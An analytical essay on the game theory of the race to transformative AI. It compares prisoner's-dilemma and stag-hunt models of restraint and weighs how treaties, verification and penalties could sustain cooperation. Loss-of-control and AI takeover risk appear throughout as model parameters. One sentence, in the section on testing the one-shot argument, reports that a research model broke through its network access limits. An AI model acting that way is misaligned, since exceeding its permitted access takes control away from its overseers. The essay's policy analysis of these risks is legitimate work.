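# Cooperation on transformative AI when the race may be run only once, and the institutions that could make it hold

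## The argument that the race to transformative AI is played only once

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are competing to build transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers more often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a system that can substitute for human thinking at most tasks, and superintelligence, for one that goes far beyond it. Several heads of these companies say they would like the competition to go more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI no faster than safety research and institutions can keep up with. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other heads of American AI firms, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, backed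 the idea soon afterwards. An open letter signed by over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. The main obstacle described in the same paper is that a firm that slows down may expect its competitors to continue at full speed and overtake it.

Rivals get past that kind of obstacle fairly often, usually because they expect to meet again. A fishing fleet that breaks its quota this year can expect the other fleets to break theirs next year. The worry about transformative AI is that rivals may not get another chance to respond, because whoever develops it first may gain so much that nothing the others do afterwards makes any difference. Could an agreement to hold back survive under those conditions, and if not on its own, could some institution sustain it?

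### One round

Game theory studies situations in which each side's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The simplest version of the race has two sides, A and B, and each makes one choice without knowing the other's. A side can cooperate by holding back as agreed (pausing, slowing down or taking precautions), or defect by racing ahead. The numbers below show how much each side values each outcome, with A's number first.

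| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and its name to Albert Tucker. The name comes from a story about two suspects under separate interrogation, who can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, but both end up worse off than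 if both had stayed silent. Whatever the exact payoffs, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to cooperating alone.

Mutual racing is also the only equilibrium of the game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. If both race, a side that switches to holding back drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because a side that switches to racing climbs from 3 to 5. A and B can promise each other restraint beforehand, but unless the promise changes the payoffs, each still does better by breaking it.

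The game changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the lone racer runs a serious risk of building something it can't control. Each side then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that AI competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

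In a stag hunt, two sides that have no wish to cheat can still fail to cooperate because of doubt about what the other will do. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one half, and otherwise it should race. But the two sides don't need a second round to cooperate, so the one-shot argument matters much less than it would if the numbers were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

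### Many rounds

Suppose A and B play the game in the first table repeatedly, and each sees after every round what the other did. Let $w$ be the weight a side puts on the next round compared with the present one, from 0 if the next round counts for nothing to 1 if it counts equally. Impatience can lower $w$, and so can a separate factor, the chance that there won't be a next round.

Suppose both sides adopt a strategy called grim trigger: hold back until the other side races once, then race in every round from then on. A side that keeps to the bargain gets 3 in every round, which is worth

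$$3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-w}.$$

A side that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 for ever after:

$$5 + w + w^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Keeping the bargain is at least as good when the first quantity is no smaller than the second. Multiply both by $1-w$ and the condition becomes $3 \ge 5(1-w) + w$, or

$$w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

The numerator is what a side gains by cheating in the round when it cheats. The denominator is the difference between its payoff in that round and its payoff in each later round, when both sides race. Keeping the bargain yields 30 and breaking it yields 14 at $w = 0.9$, compared with 3.75 and 5.25 at $w = 0.2$. The threat to race permanently after a breach is credible because once one side does so, racing is the other's best reply.

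If the sides discount the future only because the game might stop, $w = 0.5$ means a 50% chance of another round after each one, so the game lasts only two rounds on average. The threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 100 instead of 5, the condition would be $w \ge 97/99$, about 0.98, and the sides would need to expect around fifty rounds.

The general result is the folk theorem. If the sides care enough about the future, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any attainable pattern of average payoffs in which each side gets more than it could secure against opponents bent on hurting it. Here each side can always secure 1 by racing every round, so an average of 3 each qualifies. So do many worse patterns, including one with only occasional restraint, and racing in every round also remains an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible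 but not certain. It can even intensify competition, as *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found when it added repeated play to a model of the American and Chinese race to AGI.

Cooperation is known to collapse when both sides can identify the last round in advance. Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth there is no future left to protect, so both race, just as they would in a single round. Both can foresee this in the ninth. Restraint in that round can't secure restraint in the tenth, so they race in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This is backward induction, and it leaves mutual racing in every round as the only equilibrium, however many rounds are fixed in advance. If the end is uncertain, there is no known last round from which to reason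 backward, and the chance of stopping only lowers $w$.

### The argument that there is no second round

"AGI is a one-time event," write Abraham and colleagues, and once somebody has developed it, the game ends. By itself this settles less than it seems to. Nobody knows the date on which AGI will arrive, and the grim-trigger calculation can deal with a game of uncertain length. (Their own model has repeated rounds of investment, any of which might turn out to be the last, and it leaves room for cooperation under some conditions.)

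The pessimists' point is stronger. In an ordinary repeated game, the players' choices don't affect whether there is another round. In the race as the pessimists describe it, a successful defection ends the game on the defector's terms. The defector goes on getting 5 in every later round, instead of dropping to 1 after the first. Compared with the steady 3 of mutual restraint, that is a gain of 2 per round, worth $2/(1-w)$ in total, which comes to 4 at $w = 0.5$ and 20 at $w = 0.9$. Patience held the bargain together in the repeated game, but here it works against the bargain, because the more a side cares about the future, the more it wants to be the side that wins.

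Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) gives the best-known statement of this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was, and perhaps decisive enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. If AI progress is fast enough, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be decisive. The Gulf War is good evidence of what a gap of 20 to 30 years does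 on a battlefield, but only a forecast supports the claim that AI would open such a gap in a few years.

Aschenbrenner then calls the hope for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He argues that if both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that coming second by a few months could mean staying behind for good. "Breakout", a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back, would be too easy and too tempting. In a footnote, he explains that the arms control of the 1980s gives little comfort because the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads each, so a crash programme by a cheat could not have overwhelmed the other side. He compares restraint on AI to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, which would be much less stable because a few secret bombs would count for a great deal.

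Hunter Ash, who is far from sharing the worries of AI safety advocates but argues on their terms, made a related case in 2026. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, quotes it at length and disputes it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to keep weapons without firing them, knowing what would follow if it did. Ash says that if AGI would do what safety advocates expect, building it and "firing" it are the same action, so a side that refrains from building has nothing to fire back. If the other side builds in secret and its system does what its makers want, the side that held back has lost, and it can't start building its own "when the missiles are already in the air". The one exception Ash allows is that both sides might refrain out of fear of their own AGI if they put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above 50 percent.

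That comparison is with the one great case of restraint between armed rivals, while *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay by a different writer, compares the AI race with problems that get easier with time. Overfishing starts out as a prisoner's dilemma, since each fleet profits from taking more than its share whatever the others do. In the long run, the essay argues, it becomes a stag hunt. The fleets meet season after season and can punish cheating, and the gain from cheating shrinks because "an overfished sea pays nobody". The damage is also visible to everyone. Climate change follows the same path over decades of small, reversible decisions.

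According to the essay, AGI lacks all of this. Using an AI system doesn't use it up, and an early lead may grow instead of shrinking. There may be no series of small decisions in which to build trust, and one laboratory can see little of another's lead or carelessness. AGI also lacks several things that stabilised the nuclear arms race: a second strike, tests that instruments can detect from far away, and decades in which to build up diplomacy. The essay presents much of this as assumption. It says that only "the most pessimistic AGI race models" look like a single round, and that the claims about the size of the prize are disputed. But it adds that the claims can drive the race even if they are false, as long as the people who choose between building and holding back believe them. I think this is the essay's most useful point for anybody designing an agreement.

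### Four premises

These statements run together four claims that can be true or false separately.

One assumption is that a realistic lead, of months or a couple of years, is enough to give whoever gets there first an advantage that the others can never make up. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, holds a strong form of this view, in which the builder of a superintelligence that stays under control could take over every other country cheaply and at little risk. If being first brought only a temporary advantage, like a head start in selling a new product, the runner-up would recover and the race would continue.

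Another premise is that the loser has no chance to retaliate. This depends on the response window, the time in which the other side can still answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before that rival pulls away for good, so he doesn't suppose that the window has zero length. The premise therefore has to be that the breakout becomes decisive faster than the loser can respond.

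The argument also depends on the breakout staying hidden. If B could see A start racing on the first day, B would start too, and A would be choosing between 3 and 1 instead of between 3 and 5. In its June 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Even in the ordinary repeated game, slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a cheat collects 5 for two rounds before the other side notices, the weight on the next round has to be at least $\sqrt{0.5}$, about 0.71, instead of 0.5.

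Last, the argument requires that there be no later dealings that matter, whether about AI or anything else. A decisive lead does not guarantee this, because a country far stronger than its neighbours can still want their trade, raw materials or help, which they could withhold. Amadori addresses this by describing the winner's control as total and permanently unassailable, so that there is nobody left to bargain with.

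If any one of the four conditions fails, it may again be possible to penalize a defector, though the penalty may not be large enough to deter defection. Even if all four hold, restraint could still be rational, because a stag hunt has a cooperative equilibrium even in a single round. The argument therefore also depends on the race having the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

### What an institution can alter

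Three factual questions therefore come before the design of any institution: whether the payoffs are really those of a prisoner's dilemma, whether there is no second round, and how much people cooperate in a single round without help. The answers affect what a government should do now. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but deny that any opponent is certain to, and point out that each side can influence the other's choice.

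An institution, whether a treaty, a regulator or a contract between firms, exerts that influence by changing the game. For instance, it can change the number and order of the moves. Splitting one large decision into many small ones lowers the stakes of each and lets each side react to what the other has done. Order also matters, at least in a stag hunt, where B's best reply is to hold back if it sees A hold back first. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, B's best reply is to race anyway, which leaves A with a payoff of 0.

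It can let the parties bind themselves. A gains nothing by binding itself alone, for the same reason. A conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that takes effect only if the other side is also bound, rules out the payoffs of 5 and 0 and leaves a choice between 3 and 1.

It can change what each side knows, above all how soon each learns that the other has started racing. It can also change the payoffs. With the numbers in the first table, a penalty over 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did, provided that someone can still collect the penalty from the winner.

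## Working out whether the payoffs are a prisoner's dilemma

An agreement to hold back can survive a single round if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but the payoffs given so far were only illustrations. Judging a real agreement requires payoffs built from quantities that analysts can at least try to estimate, such as the size of the prize and the danger of hurrying.

### A model with four quantities

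Abraham and colleagues do this for two countries that choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes effort away from reducing risk. One of the two is certain to reach AGI first. The model has four quantities:

- $A$ is what a country gets if it arrives first.
- $B$ is what it gets if it arrives second and adopts the technology later.
- $x$ is the chance that a cautious country still arrives first against one that races. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance.
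- $c$ is a cost that falls on both countries if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

One can think of $c$ as the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by how much racing raises its probability. Suppose $A=100$, $B=20$ and $x=0.3$. A cautious country facing a racer then has a 30% chance of 100 and a 70% chance of 20, so its expected payoff is $44-c$. The racer has the opposite odds, so its expected payoff is $76-c$. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each situation, for a low and a high value of $c$.

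| | Formula | With these numbers | $c=10$ | $c=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | $0.5A+0.5B$ | $60$ | 60 | 60 |
| **It races alone** | $(1-x)A+xB-c$ | $76-c$ | 66 | 51 |
| **Both race** | $0.5A+0.5B-c$ | $60-c$ | 50 | 35 |
| **It holds back alone** | $xA+(1-x)B-c$ | $44-c$ | 34 | 19 |

With $c=10$, the payoffs are a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (66 against 60) or races (50 against 34), yet both prefer mutual restraint (60 each) to mutual racing (50 each). With $c=25$, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by holding back too and only 51 by racing. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a country whose rival races gets 35 by racing and 19 by holding back.

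To find where the game changes, subtract the payoff from mutual restraint from the payoff from racing alone:

$$(1-x)A+xB-c-(0.5A+0.5B)=(0.5-x)(A-B)-c.$$

If $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ is larger than $c$, a player gains by racing alone and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is larger, the game is a stag hunt. Here the boundary is at $c = 0.2\times 80=16$.

The same number fixes how much trust a stag hunt needs. Racing always adds 16 to a country's expected prize, whether the rival races or not. But it adds the cost $c$ only if the rival is holding back, because a racing rival has already brought that cost on both of them. So if $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when $qc$ exceeds 16, or

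$$q>\frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}.$$

A country needs to be more than 94% confident in its rival at $c=17$, just over the boundary, but only 64% at $c=25$ and 10% at $c=160$. Just over the boundary, then, an agreement is possible only between sides that are nearly sure of each other. The shared danger must be much larger for an agreement to be possible despite serious doubt.

The boundary depends on how much better it is to win than to come second, and on how much caution slows a country down. If coming second were worth 60 instead of 20, the boundary would fall from 16 to 8. If caution slowed a country so little that it still won 45% of the time against a racer, the boundary would fall to 4. Abraham and colleagues also mention that the second mover might do better than the first by learning from the first mover's work, which would remove the reason to race.

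### The chance of losing control

Their version of restraint is a slower race, whereas the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a full stop, in which nobody builds superintelligence and each side's payoff is zero. Winning the race with a system that stays under control has a payoff of $W$. Losing to such a system has a payoff of $-W$, assuming the winner takes what the loser had. The winner loses control of its system with probability $p$, in which case both sides get $-D$, the payoff from doom.

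A side that builds alone is certain to get there first, so it expects $(1-p)W-pD$. Once this falls below zero, the side would rather stop as long as the other does. That happens when

$$p>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary lies at a 10% chance of losing control, and if it is 99 times as bad, the boundary falls to 1%. The formula gives Ash's figure of 50% only when doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The post treats the factor of nine as conservative because doom here means a permanent loss of human control and probably extinction.

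These percentages need the same correction as the boundary of 16 in the RAND model. The required trust, calculated the same way, is $q>(1-p)W/(pD)$. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side facing a risk of exactly 10% should stop only if it is certain its rival will too. At a 15% risk it needs to be 63% confident, and at 20% it needs to be 44% confident.

The post rightly adds that the boundary doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of defeat can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear makes the sides less likely to cooperate in a stag hunt. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, instead of equally bad, then at a 20% risk the confidence a side needs that the other will cooperate rises from 44% to 62%.

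### An older model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal account of how competition erodes precautions. Each team in the model has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

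Enmity makes disaster more likely and, less obviously, so does information about rivals. For two teams at full enmity whose skill also varies between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's skill, and 67% if both teams know both. At half that enmity, the chances are 0% and 42%. Information raises the risk because the leading team cuts its precautions to stay in front when it can see a rival close behind.

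An agreement that depends on openness could avoid this effect if inspections showed whether a rival was keeping its word without revealing how capable it was. The effect in the model comes from information about a rival's capability, whereas cooperation in a stag hunt depends on knowing whether the rival is keeping its word.

Armstrong and colleagues also left out enmities above 1 and gave disaster the lowest payoff on the scale, equal to defeat at full enmity. A team at full enmity therefore has no reason to prefer a rival's safe victory to disaster. The newer models allow disaster to be far worse than defeat, which makes the cooperative equilibrium possible.

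### When one side is ahead

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) keep the idea that safety slows a side down, but remove that cap and let one side start with a lead. Each state either pauses, which removes all risk of catastrophe from its own system, or races, which leaves a 15% risk. They based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one of those surveys, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such disasters at least a 10% chance. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of $C$. In the harshest case, the loser of a safe race gets nothing.

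If two equal rivals with a fairly clear idea of what it takes to build superintelligence both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. In the paper's setting for such rivals, racing while the other pauses raises a side's chance of winning to 82%, which is worth $0.82\times(0.85-0.15C)$. Once $C$ reaches about 1.59, pausing is the better response to a rival that pauses. $C$ must reach about 8.86 before pausing is also the better response to a rival that races. Between those two values the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.86, each side would pause whatever the other did.

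The lower threshold drops to 0.81 if a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing. It drops to 0.76 if the two sides are twice as uncertain about what superintelligence requires, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less.

When one side is ahead, the two sides have different incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once $C$ reaches 1.35, since it will probably win anyway and has little reason to take the risk. The laggard keeps racing against a cautious leader until $C$ reaches 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. An agreement in that range has to satisfy the laggard, and a shared warning about risk may not be enough.

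Two features of the model make restraint look more attractive than it would be under a real ban. Even when both sides pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence, so the "moratorium" is really careful development. And a side that pauses while the other races still wins 18% of the time. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, no value of $C$ would make it worth pausing alone.

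### Whether winning alone is a prize

So far the lone racer's reward has been an assumed number. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who favour racing have misjudged this reward, even on their own assumptions. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a racer should then expect.

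A state racing to build superintelligence should expect an attack. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to strike data centres and chip plants before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. The racing state avoids this only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, which contradicts the assumption that states are well informed; if the project stays secret, which is unlikely for one of that size; or if the rival thinks it can win the race itself, which means that the racing state's victory is not assured.

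A state that races also has reason to fear its own system. An AI that can defeat a superpower's armed forces is just as dangerous to the state that built it if control fails. Such a decisive advantage would require capabilities to jump too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave very little time to adapt methods of control. Even if control holds, whoever commands the system could overpower the rest of their own country and end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

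Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and its cautious rival gets 0, restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other side will hold back is above one ninth. They infer that even far from perfect verification could be good enough.

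The argument is effective against Aschenbrenner because it uses his own assumptions, but it is too quick to conclude that danger would lead to restraint. Katzke and Futerman hold that a "non-negligible probability" of these outcomes is enough to make both sides prefer not to build, and the other models show that it isn't. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 5% risk of it is hardly negligible, yet the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The expected attack depends on a rival noticing in time and being able to act. Concentration of power would harm citizens, but the few people who would hold that power are also the ones deciding whether to race, and some of them might see it as a gain.

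### How the optimistic reading can fail

All of these results assume that the two sides see roughly the same game. If, in RAND's numbers, one country believes that $c$ is 25 and the other believes it is 10, the second will race whatever the first does. The first can predict this, and its best response is to race too. One country's optimism about risk is therefore enough to remove the cooperative equilibrium. Such disagreement seems likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are often far off, so governments may well disagree about who is ahead and what a lead is worth.

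A leader may also give shared ruin less weight than the public would. If $c$ is 25 but the leader gives it only three fifths of its full weight, the effective $c$ is 15, just below the boundary of 16. A leader may also have a personal stake in the prize. One commenter on the forum post observed that superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make $W$ enormous for an ageing head of state or a company founder.

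A side that is confident enough of winning may prefer mutual racing to a mutual stop, a preference game theorists call deadlock. In the forum model, if one side expects to win four times out of five and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that side prefers racing at any risk of doom below about 6%. Better verification can't help, because the confident side gains nothing from the agreement even if everyone keeps it. It would agree to stop only if it got something else in return or lowered its estimate of its odds.

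Katzke and Futerman themselves show how doubt about a rival can lead to racing in a stag hunt. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It also regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A state that cares only about survival would then build. Here 80% confidence that the rival will hold back is not enough to justify restraint, whereas 12% would be enough in the illustration above. The results differ mostly because the leaders in the two cases differ on how much worse extinction would be than defeat.

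### Accidents as warnings

Many people hope that a serious but survivable AI accident would push the parties over the boundary. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In this model the winner takes everything. A side that deploys AGI first pays a cost $I$, and with probability $\pi$ the system is safe and yields a prize $V$. Otherwise both sides suffer a ruinous loss $D$. The comparison is between leading and following:

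$$\underbrace{\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I}_{\text{deploy first}}\quad\text{against}\quad\underbrace{-(1-\pi)D}_{\text{let the rival deploy}}$$

The ruin term is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so deploying first is better whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. Suppose $I=10$, $\pi=0.8$ and $D=100$. Each side deploys first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the suicide region. If $D$ grows to 500, the gap runs from 12.5 to 137.5. So if an accident led everyone to believe that ruin would be five times worse, the decision to deploy would stay the same but become more irrational for the two sides jointly.

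Fear of a catastrophe may even speed up the race. If a side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then deploying first also lowers the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth another 10 at $D=100$. That cancels the whole cost $I$, and the threshold drops from 12.5 to zero. Among people who trust themselves more than their rivals, those most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

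The result contradicts the RAND model less than it appears to. The cost $c$ drops out of that model too, but only when the rival is racing. The choice is then between $44-c$ and $60-c$, so racing is better by 16 at any $c$. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while *Strategic Preemption* describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. In that setting, the rival deploys if one side waits, so there is no option in which neither side deploys.

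Whether a warning works therefore depends on what each side expects of the other. If both are sure that the other will go ahead, a bigger $D$ changes nothing. If they are still unsure, and an accident doubles both sides' estimate of $c$ from 25 to 50, the confidence each needs in the other falls from 64% to 32%. An accident can also lead people to think that control is less likely, rather than that ruin is worse. This has some effect even in Tan's model. If $\pi$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the prize has to be worth 20 before anybody deploys, instead of 12.5. Tan allows that an accident could matter if it led governments to change the payoffs themselves, for instance by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for it.

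### Telling the two games apart

That companies and countries are racing now is weak evidence about which game they are in, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each side races if it expects the other to. Promises of restraint don't settle the question either. In RAND's stag hunt with $c=25$, a country that means to race gets 51 if its rival holds back and 35 if its rival races, so it would like its rival to believe in an agreement, just as a country that means to hold back would.

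A side that thinks the other is holding back will slow down in a stag hunt but press on in a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence of a stag hunt would be a laboratory or government that delayed a project after learning that its closest rival had delayed one, or that accepted inspections capable of exposing its own cheating. A refusal to accept inspections is harder to interpret, because fear of espionage can also lead a side to refuse. It would also help to know how many months precautions add to a project, whether planners regard second place as tolerable, and what officials say about loss of control in private.

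AI company leaders and governments seem to see the payoffs differently. According to the forum post, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Altman calls it "not zero" and Hassabis thinks it probably isn't negligible. Anyone who puts the chance at 10% or more and thinks doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good is at or past the boundary for a ban. Governments look less worried. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that experts, the public and policymakers have come to see losing control as worse since 2023, but concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump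 has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

China's preferences are less clear. Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but it is hard to tell how much weight to give that. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If China is holding back and American leaders come to believe it, their response will be unusually good evidence of their own preferences. If they slowed down, they would be acting like players in a stag hunt, whereas continuing at full speed would show that they still think the prize outweighs the shared risk.

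## Testing whether there is really no second round

AGI developers make many decisions before AGI arrives, even if it arrives only once. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model broke through its network access limits, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors can respond to such decisions if they learn of them in time, but OpenAI did not disclose its pause until 18 November, nearly seven weeks after it ended.

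The one-shot argument holds only if the lead lasts, the loser has no time to retaliate, the breakout stays hidden, and no later dealings matter. The retaliation condition is the easiest to model.

### A sprint that may not finish in time

Abraham and colleagues extend their two-country model to a race of unknown length. In each round, both countries choose the cautious or the accelerated pace. With probability $p$, AGI doesn't arrive and they play another round. With probability $1-p$, it arrives and they get the payoffs of the single-round game: $A$ for coming first, $B$ for coming second, and a shared cost $c$ if either is racing at that moment. As before, $x$ is a cautious country's chance of beating a racer. A round without AGI brings interim returns, such as income from better products. Each country gets $C$ if both are cautious and $D$ if both race, and a country racing alone gets $F$.

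If each country picks a pace at the start and keeps to it until AGI arrives, extra rounds without interim returns make no difference. More rounds help only if the countries can react to each other.

Now suppose that they can, and that both adopt grim trigger. If both stay cautious, each has an even chance of $A$ or $B$ in the end and collects $C$ in every round before that. The expected number of rounds without AGI is $p/(1-p)$, so keeping the agreement is worth

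$$\frac{A+B}{2}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,C.$$

A country that breaks it races alone for one round, after which both race until the end. That is worth

$$\frac{A+B}{2}-c+(1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)+pF+\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,D.$$

The cost $c$ appears in full because, after the breach, somebody will be racing whenever AGI arrives. But the cheat's better odds of winning count only if AGI arrives during the one round in which it races alone, which has probability $1-p$. The last two terms are the interim returns from that round and from all the later ones. With interim returns set to zero, keeping the agreement is better when

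$$c>(1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B).$$

With $A=100$, $B=20$ and $x=0.3$, the right-hand side is $16(1-p)$. At $c=10$, cooperation fails in a single round but holds in the repeated game once $p$ exceeds 0.375. At $p=0.8$, for example, a one-round sprint still costs the full 10 but adds only 3.2 to the cheat's expected prize, because it will probably not produce AGI before the rival joins in.

The threat to race after a breach is still credible, but carrying it out would lower each country's expected payoff from 60 to 50. Both would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, and a cheat may count on being forgiven. If they raced for only one round after a breach and then returned to restraint, $p$ would have to exceed 0.6, rather than 0.375, for restraint to hold.

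Interim returns can strengthen or weaken the agreement. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation holds for a large enough $p$ as long as $C$ exceeds $D$, so that the countries earn more along the way when both are cautious. If mutual racing earns more, a long race weakens the agreement. With $C=1$, $D=2$ and $F=3$, the agreement holds at $p=0.8$ but fails at $p=0.9$, because the income lost over the longer wait outweighs the danger avoided. Companies whose sales depend on frequent new models may be in that position.

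### How long the rival can take to respond

The calculation assumes that the rival sees the sprint before the next round begins, so a "round" is best understood as the time the rival needs to notice and respond. If a sprint stays hidden for two rounds, the chance that AGI fails to arrive in both, $p^2$, must exceed 0.375, so $p$ must exceed 0.61.

Suppose AGI is two years away on average, with the same chance of arriving each month until it does. The agreement then survives if the rival can respond within 23 months when $c=10$, but within only about three months when $c=2$. So whether the claim that the loser can't retaliate holds depends on how quickly the loser can respond, how close AGI is and how much both sides fear a reckless finish.

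The model also assumes that racing changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, which may make cooperation look easier than it is. If racing by one country cut the chance of a round without AGI from 0.5 to 0.3, racing alone would add 11.2 to that country's expected prize, and an agreement that held at $c=10$ would fail.

A failed sprint also gives the cheat no lasting lead, because the odds return to even once both race. If the cheat kept a 60% chance of winning after the rival joined in, $p$ would have to exceed 0.75. If it kept its full 70%, the extra rounds would be useless and the boundary would return to $c=16$. A lasting lead can therefore weaken retaliation even if it is not decisive.

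### When the end comes into view

The model also keeps $p$ constant, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that $p$ may change as the technology advances. Suppose both countries know that $p$ will fall below 0.375 on some date and stay there. From that date they will race regardless of what happened before, so by backward induction the agreement fails in every earlier period too, including the present.

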